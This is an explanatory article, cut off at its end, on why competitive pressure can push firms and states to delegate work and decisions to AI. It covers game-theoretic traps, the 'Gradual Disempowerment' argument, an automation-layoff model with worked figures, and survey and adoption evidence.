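# Why one actor cannot stop competitive delegation to AI, and what can

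## What does it mean for competition to force delegation to AI?

An organisation delegates to AI when it gives an AI system work or decisions that its people used to handle. Organisations often do this to cut costs or work faster, but a firm or a state may also delegate because its rivals already have, or because it expects them to. Such competitive delegation can leave all the competitors, or the public, worse off than if everyone had held back, and a single competitor that sees this coming may be unable to do much about it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the tools for analysing the problem.

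### Two insurers and a routine decision

Suppose two insurance companies sell the same household policy, and staff at each check routine claims before the company pays or refuses them. An AI system could decide the claims alone for a fraction of the cost, with somewhat more mistakes. If one company drops the human check, it can cut its premiums and draw customers from the other. If both drop it, neither gains customers, the lower premiums cancel most of the saving, and stories of wrongly refused claims discourage people from buying household policies from any company. The table gives invented profits for each combination, with the first company's figure before the second's.

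| | Second company keeps review | Second company delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **First company keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First company delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second company keeps its reviewers, the first earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by delegating. If the second company delegates, the first earns 1 by keeping its reviewers and 2 by delegating. The first company earns more by delegating in both cases, so delegating is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others choose. The second company faces the same figures, so both delegate and earn 2 each. Neither has miscalculated, but each would have earned 3 if both had kept their reviewers. Game theorists call the two-player version of this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The general version, with any number of players, is a collective action trap.

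The loss comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who acts. A company that delegates adds 1 to its own profit and takes 2 from its rival's, but it has reason to consider only its own gain. When both delegate, each gains 1 from its own choice and loses 2 because of its rival's choice, so each ends up 1 below where it started.

Suppose both companies have delegated and a consumer group urges the first to bring its reviewers back. That company is the addressee of the recommendation, meaning the actor being asked to act. If it complies, its profit falls from 2 to 1 and its rival's rises from 2 to 4. The rival is then a free rider, because it benefits from another's restraint without holding back itself. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of pollution. One person's cleaner conduct makes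 too small a difference for anyone to notice, so each person leaves the effort to others until a law compels them all.

The consumer group's request is not incentive-compatible, because following it is not the company's best choice, given the company's aims and what its rival will do. A fine of 2 on any company that drops human review would change that. Against a rival that keeps its reviewers, a company would then earn 2 by delegating and 3 by keeping its own. Against a rival that delegates, it would earn 0 by delegating and 1 by keeping its reviewers. The group might do better to address the legislature that could impose the fine, though it would have to explain why legislators would want to. That explanation would be part of a theory of change, which is an account of who must do what, and why they would, for a recommendation to have its effect. The group's request to bring back the reviewers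 leaves out why the company would do so.

### Hockey helmets

People in such a game may reasonably want a rule that binds everyone, even if they would not follow it alone. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), is the classic statement of this point. It opens with Teddy Green, a Boston Bruins player who had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, and a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why professionals still played without helmets. Some players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and some feared ridicule. One said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't because the others didn't. He added, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them". Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would now wear a helmet whatever anybody thought, but Schelling noted that he did not.

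A player can consistently refuse to wear a helmet and vote for a rule requiring one. If he wears one alone, he accepts a handicap that his opponents do not share, whereas a rule gives nobody an advantage. The rule can also change how wearing a helmet looks to others. Schelling observed that a player who chooses to wear one may look cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

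The rest of the paper extends the prisoner's dilemma from two people to many. Everyone faces the same either-or choice, and each person's payoff depends only on how many of the others choose each way. The most important number is *k*, Schelling's label for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by holding back together even if everyone else carries on. For the two insurers, *k* is 2, so they gain from holding back only if both do it. In larger populations, *k* varies with the problem. If enough whaling ships hunt without limit, the rest gain nothing from restraint, however many of them there are. But a group large enough to split the cost of a lighthouse comes out ahead, however many others use the light without paying. Whether a partial agreement among AI users can work depends on which of these cases their situation resembles.

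Schelling also distinguished better outcomes that sustain themselves once everybody expects them from those that need coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. The first kind occurs in the assurance game, in which each actor prefers to hold back if it expects the others to. He cautioned in a footnote that organising restraint is the group's problem and not necessarily ours, since conspirators setting up a monopoly face the same difficulty. If the only harm from dropping human review were lower premiums, the insurers' customers would have no reason to help the insurers restrain themselves.

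The history of helmets is less tidy than the example. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players left to themselves "invariably" skate bareheaded, yet almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. But Barry (2019), in *Helmet holdouts*, puts the share of bareheaded players in the National Hockey League at about 30 percent in 1978–79, the last season before the league required helmets of new entrants. Most players were therefore already wearing one before the requirement, and the holdouts mostly cited comfort, vision and habit. The league made helmets optional again in 1992. According to Barry (2016), in *The NHL's five most memorable gimmicks from the 1990s*, only one more player took his off for regular play, and he soon put it back on. If going bareheaded had still been the dominant strategy, many more would have done the same. Habits and expectations had both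 shifted by then, and the episode does not let us separate their effects, but it does suggest that a choice can stop being a trap from one decade to the next.

Writers usually cite two other works of the period alongside Schelling's. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational members of a large group will not act in their common interest unless coercion or a separate incentive makes it worthwhile for each of them, though he thought small groups were more complicated. Hardin (1968) gave the remedy its best-known name, "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", in *The Tragedy of the Commons*.

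### The claim about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that competition of this kind could cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In its account, all three serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over those roles, institutions depend less on people and face less pressure to look after them.

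Competition is much of the reason that firms and states would delegate to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the allocation of resources, which would press firms to hand over much more than routine tasks. Firms that keep strict human oversight would then probably fall behind those that cede substantial control, and might become uncompetitive. States face the same pressure from other states. A country that relies on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind one that gives more power to AI, and first-mover advantages, such as those in military applications, encourage early adoption. The claim is less hedged in the paper's summary than in its body, with those who resist said to "eventually be displaced by those who do not".

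*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the first steps with a financial firm whose AI trading systems outcompete human traders. This looks like success to the firm and encourages its competitors to adopt AI too. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI systems' advice, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy.

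Competition can force delegation to AI in two ways. In the first, which the insurers' table shows, managers may look at their rivals and choose to delegate. In the second, firms that do not delegate lose customers and capital until the firms that did make up most of the market. This second mechanism does not require anybody to reason strategically, but it does require that delegating is an advantage. An organisation that hands decisions to a system worse than its staff should expect to lose customers and capital to firms that did not.

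Not all delegation to AI is driven by competition. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that governments tax and regulate human labour far more heavily than AI, and that AI systems, unlike officials, do not form independent power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A government might value that obedience even if it had no foreign rivals. An agreement among rivals would not remove such motives.

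The comparison with hockey is also weaker because the harm falls on different people. Players without helmets endanger themselves, so they have a reason to ask for a rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, much of the harm falls on workers, citizens and people not yet born, while the organisations that delegate may prosper for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies building AI already have an incentive to oppose some forms of regulation. Competitors have much less motive to want a rule when the harm falls on outsiders rather than on each other, so someone else has to ask for it.

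These claims rest on argument rather than measurement. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper in 2025 as a position paper, a category for papers that defend a view. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are, and notes that capable AI might help people solve the problem as it arises. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the mechanisms behind this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

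### Development, labour and authority

Competition might speed up three things that writers on the subject often conflate: the development of more capable AI, the replacement of workers by AI, and the transfer of decision authority to it. One can happen without the others. A laboratory may race to build a stronger model while its own managers make every decision. An insurer may dismiss half its clerks and have the rest make the final decision on each claim, or it may keep every clerk and instruct them to approve whatever the system recommends. Delegation covers the replacement of workers and the transfer of authority. Development produces the systems that make delegation attractive, but it is a separate activity, and evidence about a race to build AI does not show that anyone is handing over decisions.

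Competition can push every actor toward the same choice without leaving them worse off, as the AI development game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates. In each round, a lone unsafe developer earns 2.4 and its safe rival 0.6, two unsafe developers earn 2 each, and two safe ones earn 1 each. Unsafe development is therefore the dominant strategy, as delegation is for the insurers, but within a single round there is no trap, because both players do better when both are unsafe. The trap appears only with the risk that builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, which is less than 59 once the probability of disaster passes about 13 percent. A delegation trap likewise requires both that each firm gains by delegating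 and that all of them, or the public, would be better off if none did.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses a mathematical model, rather than data, to show how competition can push firms to replace workers against the firms' shared interest. In the model, several identical firms each choose what share of their workforce to replace. A firm that automates keeps all the savings in wages, but most of the lost spending can fall on other firms, because its former workers also bought from its rivals. In the limiting case where every task is equally easy to automate, each firm replaces its entire workforce, even though joint restraint would raise all their profits. This result depends on displaced workers not recovering their lost income elsewhere. The model also doesn't specify who makes the decisions in the automated firms.

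Decision authority is closest to what worries Kulveit and colleagues, but the later literature on it is thinner. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will inevitably conclude that AI should replace human operators, since failing to adopt a superior system may look irresponsible. It adds that preserving human authority, even in adversary nations, may serve everyone's security better. This resembles the insurers' game, but it is a forecast about commanders and is not based on observations of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, places the delegation of key decisions in a separate risk category, loss of human agency and autonomy. The category's definition does not mention rivalry, so concern about this risk is not evidence that competition causes it.

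*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use language models in practice, including how individual users give up their own judgement. It connects this to the larger scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, but it studies individuals talking to an assistant, who may defer to it for reasons unrelated to competition. The paper does predict that people will compete against human-AI teams before they face autonomous AI agents.

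## Why does it not help when one firm holds back?

The two insurers could only keep their reviewers or drop them all, and each had a single rival. Most firms can choose how much to delegate and have several rivals. *The AI Layoff Trap* (June 2026 version), by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, allows for both. Its model covers only the replacement of workers, which is one part of delegation, but it is simple enough to calculate what one firm achieves by holding back while the rest keep replacing workers.

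### Savings, lost spending and profit

Suppose *N* firms of equal size sell the same product and have the same number of task-positions, each filled by a worker at wage *w*. An AI system can do the same work for *c*, so automating a position saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each firm chooses a share α of its positions to automate. It starts with the easiest tasks, and each further task is harder to fit into its operations. This integration cost is *k*α²/2 per position, where *k* measures the difficulty and is unrelated to Schelling's *k*.

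The workers are also customers who spend a share λ of their income on the product. Those who lose their positions recover a share η of their old wage *w* through new jobs, benefits or other sources, so each automated position removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* of spending on the product. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on it. The *N* firms sell equal quantities at a single price, so each bears 1/*N* of any fall in spending.

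A firm's profit per position, compared with what it would earn if no firm automated, is then

*s*α − ℓᾱ − *k*α²/2

where ᾱ is the average automation rate across all *N* firms. The first term is the saving on wages, the second is the fall in the firm's sales, and the third is the integration cost.

A firm that automates slightly more gains *s*. It pays an extra *k*α for integration and loses ℓ/*N* in sales, its share of the spending it destroys. Its profit is highest where the gain equals the two costs, at an automation rate of α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If the firms set a common rate to maximise their total profit, they would count all of ℓ and choose (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k* if both lie between 0 and 1.

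Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with example values, not estimates, of *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, *N* = 7 and *k* = 1. With these values, automating a position saves a firm 0.7 and destroys 0.35 of spending, but the firm loses only 0.05 of that. Each firm therefore automates 65 percent of its positions, although all seven would earn the most if each automated 35 percent.

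### One firm out of seven

Suppose one of the seven firms accepts this analysis and cuts its automation to 35 percent alone. The table shows its profit if it has 1,000 positions, measured in workers' wages and relative to what it would earn if nobody automated.

| | The other six automate 65% | The other six automate 35% |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm automates 65%** | 16 | 106 |
| **The firm automates 35%** | −29 | 61 |

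If the firm holds back alone, it goes from 16 to −29, a loss equal to 45 wages, or 0.045 of a wage per position. It gives up 210 in wage savings, avoids 150 in integration costs, and gets back 15 in sales because the workers it keeps have more to spend. Each of the six rivals also gains 15 in sales without doing anything. The firm keeps 300 people it would otherwise have replaced, but average automation across the sector falls only from 65 to about 61 percent.

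If all seven firms go down to 35 percent, each loses 45 through its own restraint and gains 15 from the restraint of each of the other six, so each ends up 45 better off. If only one firm holds back, the sector as a whole still gains, but only a seventh as much. That firm loses 45, while its rivals together gain 90 without holding back themselves.

A firm loses much less if it holds back only slightly, because profit changes slowly around its highest point. Reducing automation from 65 to 60 percent costs the firm only a little more than one wage per 1,000 positions, while each rival gains 2.5. A consumer group or union might well persuade a firm to do that much, but that would lower the sector's average by less than one percentage point. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that a coalition of some of the firms narrows the gap without closing it. Of the policies they compare, only a tax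 on each automated task closes it fully.

### More competitors, better AI and foresight

Competition makes firms less careful about automating, because each bears only part of the loss in spending that its automation causes. A monopolist bears the whole loss and automates 35 percent of positions. With two firms, each bears half and automates 52.5 percent. With a hundred, each bears a hundredth and automates almost 70 percent. If only one of the hundred cut back to 35 percent, it would lose the equivalent of about 60 wages per 1,000 positions, and the average automation rate would fall by about a third of a percentage point. Free entry does not solve the problem, because each new firm further reduces the share of the loss that every firm bears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the trap to be worst in fragmented industries rather than among dominant technology companies.

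Cheaper AI doesn't change the gap between how much firms automate and their joint optimum. If *c* falls from 0.3 to 0.2, firms automate 75 percent and the joint optimum rises to 45 percent. The gap widens if AI produces more than the worker it replaces, because a firm that automates more than its rivals then takes a larger share of sales. Suppose AI produces 10 percent more per task, customers from outside the sector spend 10 on the product, and the firms' full wage bill is 7. Each firm would then automate about 78 percent, but the joint optimum would stay at the original 35 percent because no firm gains market share when all expand equally. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is. They add that their calculation is in money and so understates what buyers gain from the extra output.

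Foresight does not help, because no firm is making a mistake. Rivals' automation lowers a firm's sales by the same amount whatever the firm does. In both columns of the table, the firm earns 45 more by automating 65 percent than by automating 35 percent. A manager who correctly predicts every rival's decision and the resulting fall in demand will still choose 65 percent. So will a manager who has agreed with all the others that the sector is automating too much, unless something makes the agreement binding.

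### Does the lost spending come back?

The trap depends on spending that leaves the firms' market and does not return, and most objections are to this assumption. Owners, for example, might spend half of their profits on the product, just as workers spend half of their wages on it. Each firm would then automate about 61 percent of its positions, while the joint optimum would stay at 35 percent. The gap remains because automating the last positions saves a firm little after integration costs, so it adds little to what owners can spend, but each automated position still removes a wage.

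A more serious objection is that money which leaves one market goes to another. Owners save the gains they do not spend, and the extra saving pushes interest rates down until somebody borrows the money to invest or consume. The seven firms then lose sales, but other firms gain them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in an economy without frictions the spending would merely move, and there would be no case for a corrective tax. They reply that the loss is real if interest rates are near zero and cannot fall further, or if displaced workers cannot borrow against their future income. They also argue that the firms which lose sales, typically mass-market producers, cannot quickly retool to serve wealthy owners. These replies are plausible, but they come from outside the model, which has no interest rate and only one period.

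In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas examines an extreme form of the same mechanism. In one example, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend only 20, so output shrinks by nearly 48 percent even though the economy could produce far more. This happens only if owners already have nearly all they want and their savings are not invested, for instance because interest rates cannot fall far enough. Imas thinks this combination is too extreme to be likely. In a later interview with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found it especially hard to believe that people with access to very advanced AI would not want to invest in more data centres.

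This is a stronger argument against an AI-driven recession than against the trap. Seven firms can lose customers in a growing economy if owners put their gains into data centres instead of the firms' product. But the argument does weaken the claim that the firms' loss is also a loss to society. The early data fit either view. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that business investment overtook consumer spending as the leading contributor to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, and read this as a possible sign of weak demand. We would also expect this shift if owners were investing their gains.

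Governments could replace the lost spending too. In the podcast interview *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, the economist Andrey Fradkin suggested to Imas that any competent central bank would prevent a collapse in demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) partly agree in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their framework, AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers. Expansionary monetary policy can turn that slump into a boom, though AI makes it harder in the short run to combine low inflation with high employment. But keeping total spending steady does not return sales to the firms that lost them.

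Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, comes closer to testing whether the harm persists when prices and interest rates adjust freely. In a scenario with heavy displacement of low-skilled workers, poor retraining, rapid obsolescence of existing capital and concentrated ownership, automation reduces long-run consumption below what it would be without automation. In a scenario with higher productivity and broader ownership, among other changes, automation raises consumption. A rough comparison with US data places the US near the boundary between these two outcomes. Bayraktar describes the pessimistic scenario as a stress test, and the model is not about rivalry between individual firms, so the paper supports the worry about lost income but does not confirm the trap.

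The comparison between 65 and 35 percent leaves out a gain to buyers. In the basic model, a firm produces the same quantity of goods however much it automates, so when spending falls, prices fall too, and buyers get the same goods for less money. The firms' profits do not include this benefit, and neither do the wages that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add when they consider workers. So 35 percent is the best rate for the firms but may not be the best for everyone.

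### New jobs and lower wages

The example assumes that displaced workers recover only 30 percent of their old wages. If they recovered 80 percent, firms would automate about 69 percent and the joint optimum would be 60 percent, which leaves a gap of 9 points instead of 30. If they recovered their full wages, both rates would be 70 percent.

Beyond that point, the effect reverses. If displaced workers move into jobs that pay 20 percent more than their old ones, automation increases demand, but each firm gets only a seventh of the benefit. The firms would therefore automate about 71 percent, when 80 percent would be best for them jointly. Persuading one firm to hold back would harm both that firm and its rivals. Anyone who uses the model to argue for restraint therefore has to show that displaced workers end up with less.

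Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that past technologies have often led to better-paid work eventually, and that building data centres and energy infrastructure may do so again. But they cite Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), who found that displaced workers had large and persistent losses of earnings. Imas described a similar case in the interview with Patel. Automating telephone operators' work took about twenty years, and the operators found other jobs, mostly at lower pay. High employment therefore does not rule out the trap, because the model depends on what people earn, not on whether they have a job.

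Wages might also fall as more people look for work, which would make automation less attractive. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.6, firms would automate 27 percent, although 9 percent would be best for them jointly. That gap is smaller than at the original wage, but it closes only if wages fall far enough to remove the incentive to automate. By then, the workers who kept their jobs would earn little more than the cost of the AI that could replace them.

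No one has yet observed the trap. Its clearest sign would be falling profits in an industry that had just laid off much of its workforce, because a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that too few workers have been displaced so far for this to happen, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if new jobs keep pace. They present their result as a vulnerability in the economy rather than a current crisis.

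### When holding back would be best if others did too

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), the closest published challenge, accepts that automation destroys demand but disputes that automating is a dominant strategy. It considers local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each can keep a full team of specialists working with the AI or let the AI take over much of the team's work. A full team improves the service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales, but it has to pay salaries even when business is slow, whereas AI costs money only when there is work to do.

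Invented figures can illustrate how this changes firms' incentives. A firm with a full team pays 100 in salaries and keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. An automated firm pays 45 in salaries and keeps 50 cents. Each firm receives 100 in sales from outside the region, plus half of what a typical local firm pays its workers. If every firm keeps its team, each sells 150 and earns 35, and one that automated alone would earn 30. If every firm has automated, each sells 122.5 and earns 16.25, and one that rebuilt its team alone would earn 10.25.

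This is an assurance game, so foresight and reassurance can matter here, but not in the layoff model. Banerjee and Wang show that firms with the same starting workforce may automate if they expect demand to shrink and rebuild their teams if they expect it to grow. They also conclude that temporary support could be enough, because firms that have rebuilt their teams want to keep them.

With the figures above, both outcomes are possible only when automation replaces between 50 and 60 percent of a team. Below that range every firm keeps its team, and above it every firm automates regardless of what it expects the others to do. As AI gets better at working without specialists, the top of the range moves down, and a sector that could have kept its teams may lose that option. Even within the range, a firm that rebuilds its team alone after the others have automated loses money. The two models differ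 on whether all firms could return to the better outcome without permanent intervention, but in both, one firm cannot bring it about by itself.

### From layoffs to decisions

The way gains and harms divide carries over from automation to decision authority. A firm that automates gets the whole saving but bears only a small part of the harm. With seven firms, each bears a seventh of the spending lost when it automates, which only reduces its automation from 70 percent to 65 percent.

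Suppose a firm gives an AI system the final say over its investments or its customers' claims, and the resulting harm is the one Kulveit and colleagues worry about, a gradual loss of human influence over the economy and the state. The firm keeps the savings and any advantage from faster or better decisions. Its owners and managers also depend on the economy and the state, but in a country of 300 million people their share of the harm is so close to zero that it gives them almost no reason to decide differently.

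This harm is much harder to quantify than ℓ. Lost spending is a sum of money that grows by the same amount with each automated position, but nobody has a comparable figure for the influence people lose when an insurer lets a system refuse claims. That influence may not shrink evenly as more firms delegate their final decisions, because people can take their work and business elsewhere when a tenth of firms have done so, but may have no alternative when nearly all have.

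When the harm falls almost entirely on outsiders, all firms may lose profits even if they hold back together, and removing competition would not help. A monopolist in the layoff model automates only 35 percent because all the customers it makes poorer are its own, but it has no similar reason to protect the public's influence over how society is run.

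## Do organisations really delegate because their rivals do?

The two insurers would both delegate even if neither knew what the other was doing, because dropping human review is profitable either way. But an executive who says that rivals are forcing the company to adopt AI means that it would have adopted AI later, or not at all, if the rivals had waited. Surveys of motives, and data on who adopted AI after whom, can only reveal decisions that respond to rivals, so they miss firms that would delegate regardless. They also cannot show whether all the firms would have been better off holding back.

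### What chief executives report

In IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025), a survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, 64 percent acknowledged that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The figure was 51 percent a year earlier (IBM, 2024), when 62 percent also said they would take more risk than their competitors to keep their edge.

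These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The statement is about "some technologies", so a chief executive could agree because of one hasty purchase, and agreeing doesn't show that the firm would have waited if its competitors had. Respondents in 2025 also reported ordinary commercial motives. About two-thirds said their organisation was choosing AI uses by return on investment, and only 37 percent thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology. IBM also sells AI and advice on using it, and its vice chairman wrote in the study's foreword that leaders who don't use AI are "making a conscious business decision not to compete".

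The consultancy BCG (2026), which also advises companies on AI, surveyed 640 chief executives and found much less of this fear. According to State of AI, a website that summarises such reports, 26 percent of those in the UK felt pressure to act on AI or risk falling behind, compared with 23 percent in the US, 8 percent in Greater China and 3 percent in India. Chinese and Indian firms have rivals too, so competition alone does not easily explain the gap. BCG suggests that Western investors scrutinise companies more closely and care more about short-term results. BCG also reported more confidence in AI where fewer chief executives felt this pressure. About three-quarters of chief executives in India and Greater China expected AI to pay off, compared with 52 percent in the US and 44 percent in the UK.

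Investor pressure is hard to separate from rivalry, because investors judge a company partly by comparing it with its competitors. A board that asks why a rival already has AI agents is passing on competitive pressure, and an agreement among the rivals to hold back would relieve that pressure. But if investors just like companies that talk about AI, such an agreement would not change their minds. Chief executives have a personal stake in either case. Half of those in BCG's survey thought their job stability depended on getting AI right. Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs* describes a similar survey of 900 chief executives, commissioned by the software company Dataiku, in which 56 percent believed that competitors had stronger AI strategies. If each compared their company with a typical rival, about half would be right to believe this, so 56 percent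 is not much higher than we should expect.

The same survey suggests that fear can also discourage delegation. The National (2026) quotes Dataiku's summary, which contrasts the 2025 fear of falling behind with a new fear of "being held accountable" for AI. The share of chief executives confident about deploying AI agents at scale fell from 41 to 31 percent in a year. An executive who expects to be blamed for an agent's mistakes has a reason to delegate less, regardless of what rivals do.

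Few surveys ask specifically about pressure from competitors. In Tech.co's *58% of Businesses Using AI Motivated by "Pressure from Competitors"* (2025), 58 percent of businesses using AI chose it as a reason, and pressure from investors was a separate option. Tech.co, a technology website, says in the same article that companies without an AI strategy will be left behind, so its figure deserves little weight.

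Even a firm that follows its rivals may not be under pressure from them. BCG classifies about 15 percent of chief executives as "followers", who often wait for clearer evidence that AI works or for competitors to set the direction. A competitor's success with AI suggests that the technology works in that line of business. A firm that adopts AI for this reason expects to gain from it, and would have no reason to want an agreement against it.

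Companies seldom discuss the wider harm from racing. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Almost none acknowledged the risk of "competitive dynamics", in which developers and states race to build and deploy AI at the expense of safety, though a company can recognise a risk without publishing it. Experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave this risk an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of the 24 they rated. Their ratings are opinions about the race between developers and states, not evidence about delegation by ordinary firms. *Unmitigated?* also cites a study of US annual filings in which companies do discuss competitive concerns about AI, but a company can warn shareholders that a rival might overtake it without considering what happens when every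 company tries to avoid being overtaken.

### Spending before the returns arrive

Firms keep spending on AI although many have seen little return so far. In IBM's 2025 survey, chief executives reported that only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) found that 12 percent of chief executives had seen AI both cut costs and raise revenue. Yet in BCG's survey, 94 percent planned to invest at least as much as before even if AI did not pay off within a year.

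Fear of rivals could explain this, but so could an expectation of later returns. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) is one of the studies that find a "J-curve", in which a new technology first lowers a firm's results and later raises them. It reports this pattern in the profits of companies that have built AI deeply into their processes, but finds little effect on productivity. A company on the falling part of the curve would look like one that had wasted its money out of fear. In IBM's 2025 survey, 85 percent of chief executives expected their investments in large-scale AI efficiency to have paid off by 2027.

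Some of those expectations were too high. Business Today (2026) reports that in 2024, 49 percent of chief executives told IBM they expected generative AI to be their main source of growth by 2026. In 2026, only 10 percent said that advanced AI was mainly driving growth. This looks more like a fashion or a forecasting mistake than a trap. Better information would help with either, whereas the firms in the layoff model automate too much even though they forecast perfectly.

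### Who adopts AI, and when

Data on what firms do could in principle settle whether rivalry drives AI adoption, which executives' answers cannot. AI use among US companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33 percent in January 2026 to 42 percent in August, according to census figures that Saeri and colleagues cite. But competitors would tend to adopt AI at about the same time even if they ignored each other, because they get access to the same tools and face similar wages and customers. To isolate the effect of rivalry, a researcher would have to find something that led one firm to adopt AI without directly making AI more attractive to its competitors, then check whether the competitors followed.

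Existing studies mostly explain adoption by the firm's own characteristics. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examines which public companies became business customers of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and when. Companies were more likely to sign up if they had higher accumulated spending per employee on research, software, or sales and administration, which the study treats as assets that complement AI. This holds among companies in the same industry and year. When technology companies and others that do a lot of research are excluded, only the link with research spending remains statistically clear. The analysis doesn't measure whether a company's competitors had already signed up, so it can't rule out that rivalry also matters.

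*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) points to another gap in its comparison of firm-level studies, some of which do not record what firms hope to achieve with AI. Pulito, Pytlikova, Schroeder and Lodefalk (2026), for example, linked surveys of Danish firms to employment records and found that firms with science graduates tended to adopt the more technical kinds of AI, while those with other graduates tended to adopt generative AI. Their data cover how widely a firm uses AI but not its objectives. Two other recent studies in the comparison, one of US firms and one of firms and workers in the US and Europe, do not record objectives either.

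*Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025), a study of firms in China, uses neighbouring firms' adoption of AI to predict a firm's own, in order to estimate how AI affects new products. Neighbours do seem to matter, but they may adopt together because they share suppliers, skilled workers or a local government that subsidises AI. The method works only if neighbours' AI affects a firm's products solely by leading the firm to adopt AI itself. That assumption would probably fail if the neighbours were rivals taking the firm's customers.

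Experiments can avoid these problems by randomly choosing who faces a rival with AI. The AI race experiment with safe and unsafe developers found that falling behind drives players toward unsafe development, which fits the idea that competition makes people less careful. But its players choose how to build AI and do not hand their own decisions to it. A closer test would let people delegate a task to an AI system that sometimes makes damaging mistakes, and vary only whether their opponent could do the same.

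### More code, but few more users

AI's effect on output is easiest to follow from one stage of work to the next in the software industry. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by about 40 percent. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to about 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software.

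Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI-assisted work at one stage and the human effort at the next. An elasticity of zero would mean extra code was useless without extra human effort, and higher values would mean one could more easily replace the other. The estimate is low enough for human review to hold back most of the gain.

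The results do not show that firms have adopted too much AI. A 30 percent increase in releases could easily justify the cost of the tools, and a firm would want it even without competitors. The study also follows individual developers, mostly through public projects, and does not cover software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues also studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, where the results look more like the trap. They found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. If apps compete for a fixed amount of attention, each firm may need AI to keep its share of users, even though the firms together gain none. But the new apps may also be worse, or users may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which explanation is right. The data also don't show what the firms earned,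 or what they would have earned if all had used less AI.

The bottleneck may matter more for what firms delegate next. If human review is what limits releases, a firm that already uses AI to write its code can gain most by letting AI review it too. The insurers faced the same choice, and a competitor's faster releases would make removing human review more tempting. We can't tell from counts of commits and releases whether firms are removing it to keep up with competitors.

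### How traders came to race in microseconds

The best-measured case of competitive delegation is financial trading, where it began before today's AI. Until the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades. Computers have since taken over nearly all of this work, and high-frequency trading firms use them to buy and sell in tiny fractions of a second. Most of these systems are not AI in the modern sense, but they make decisions that people used to make.

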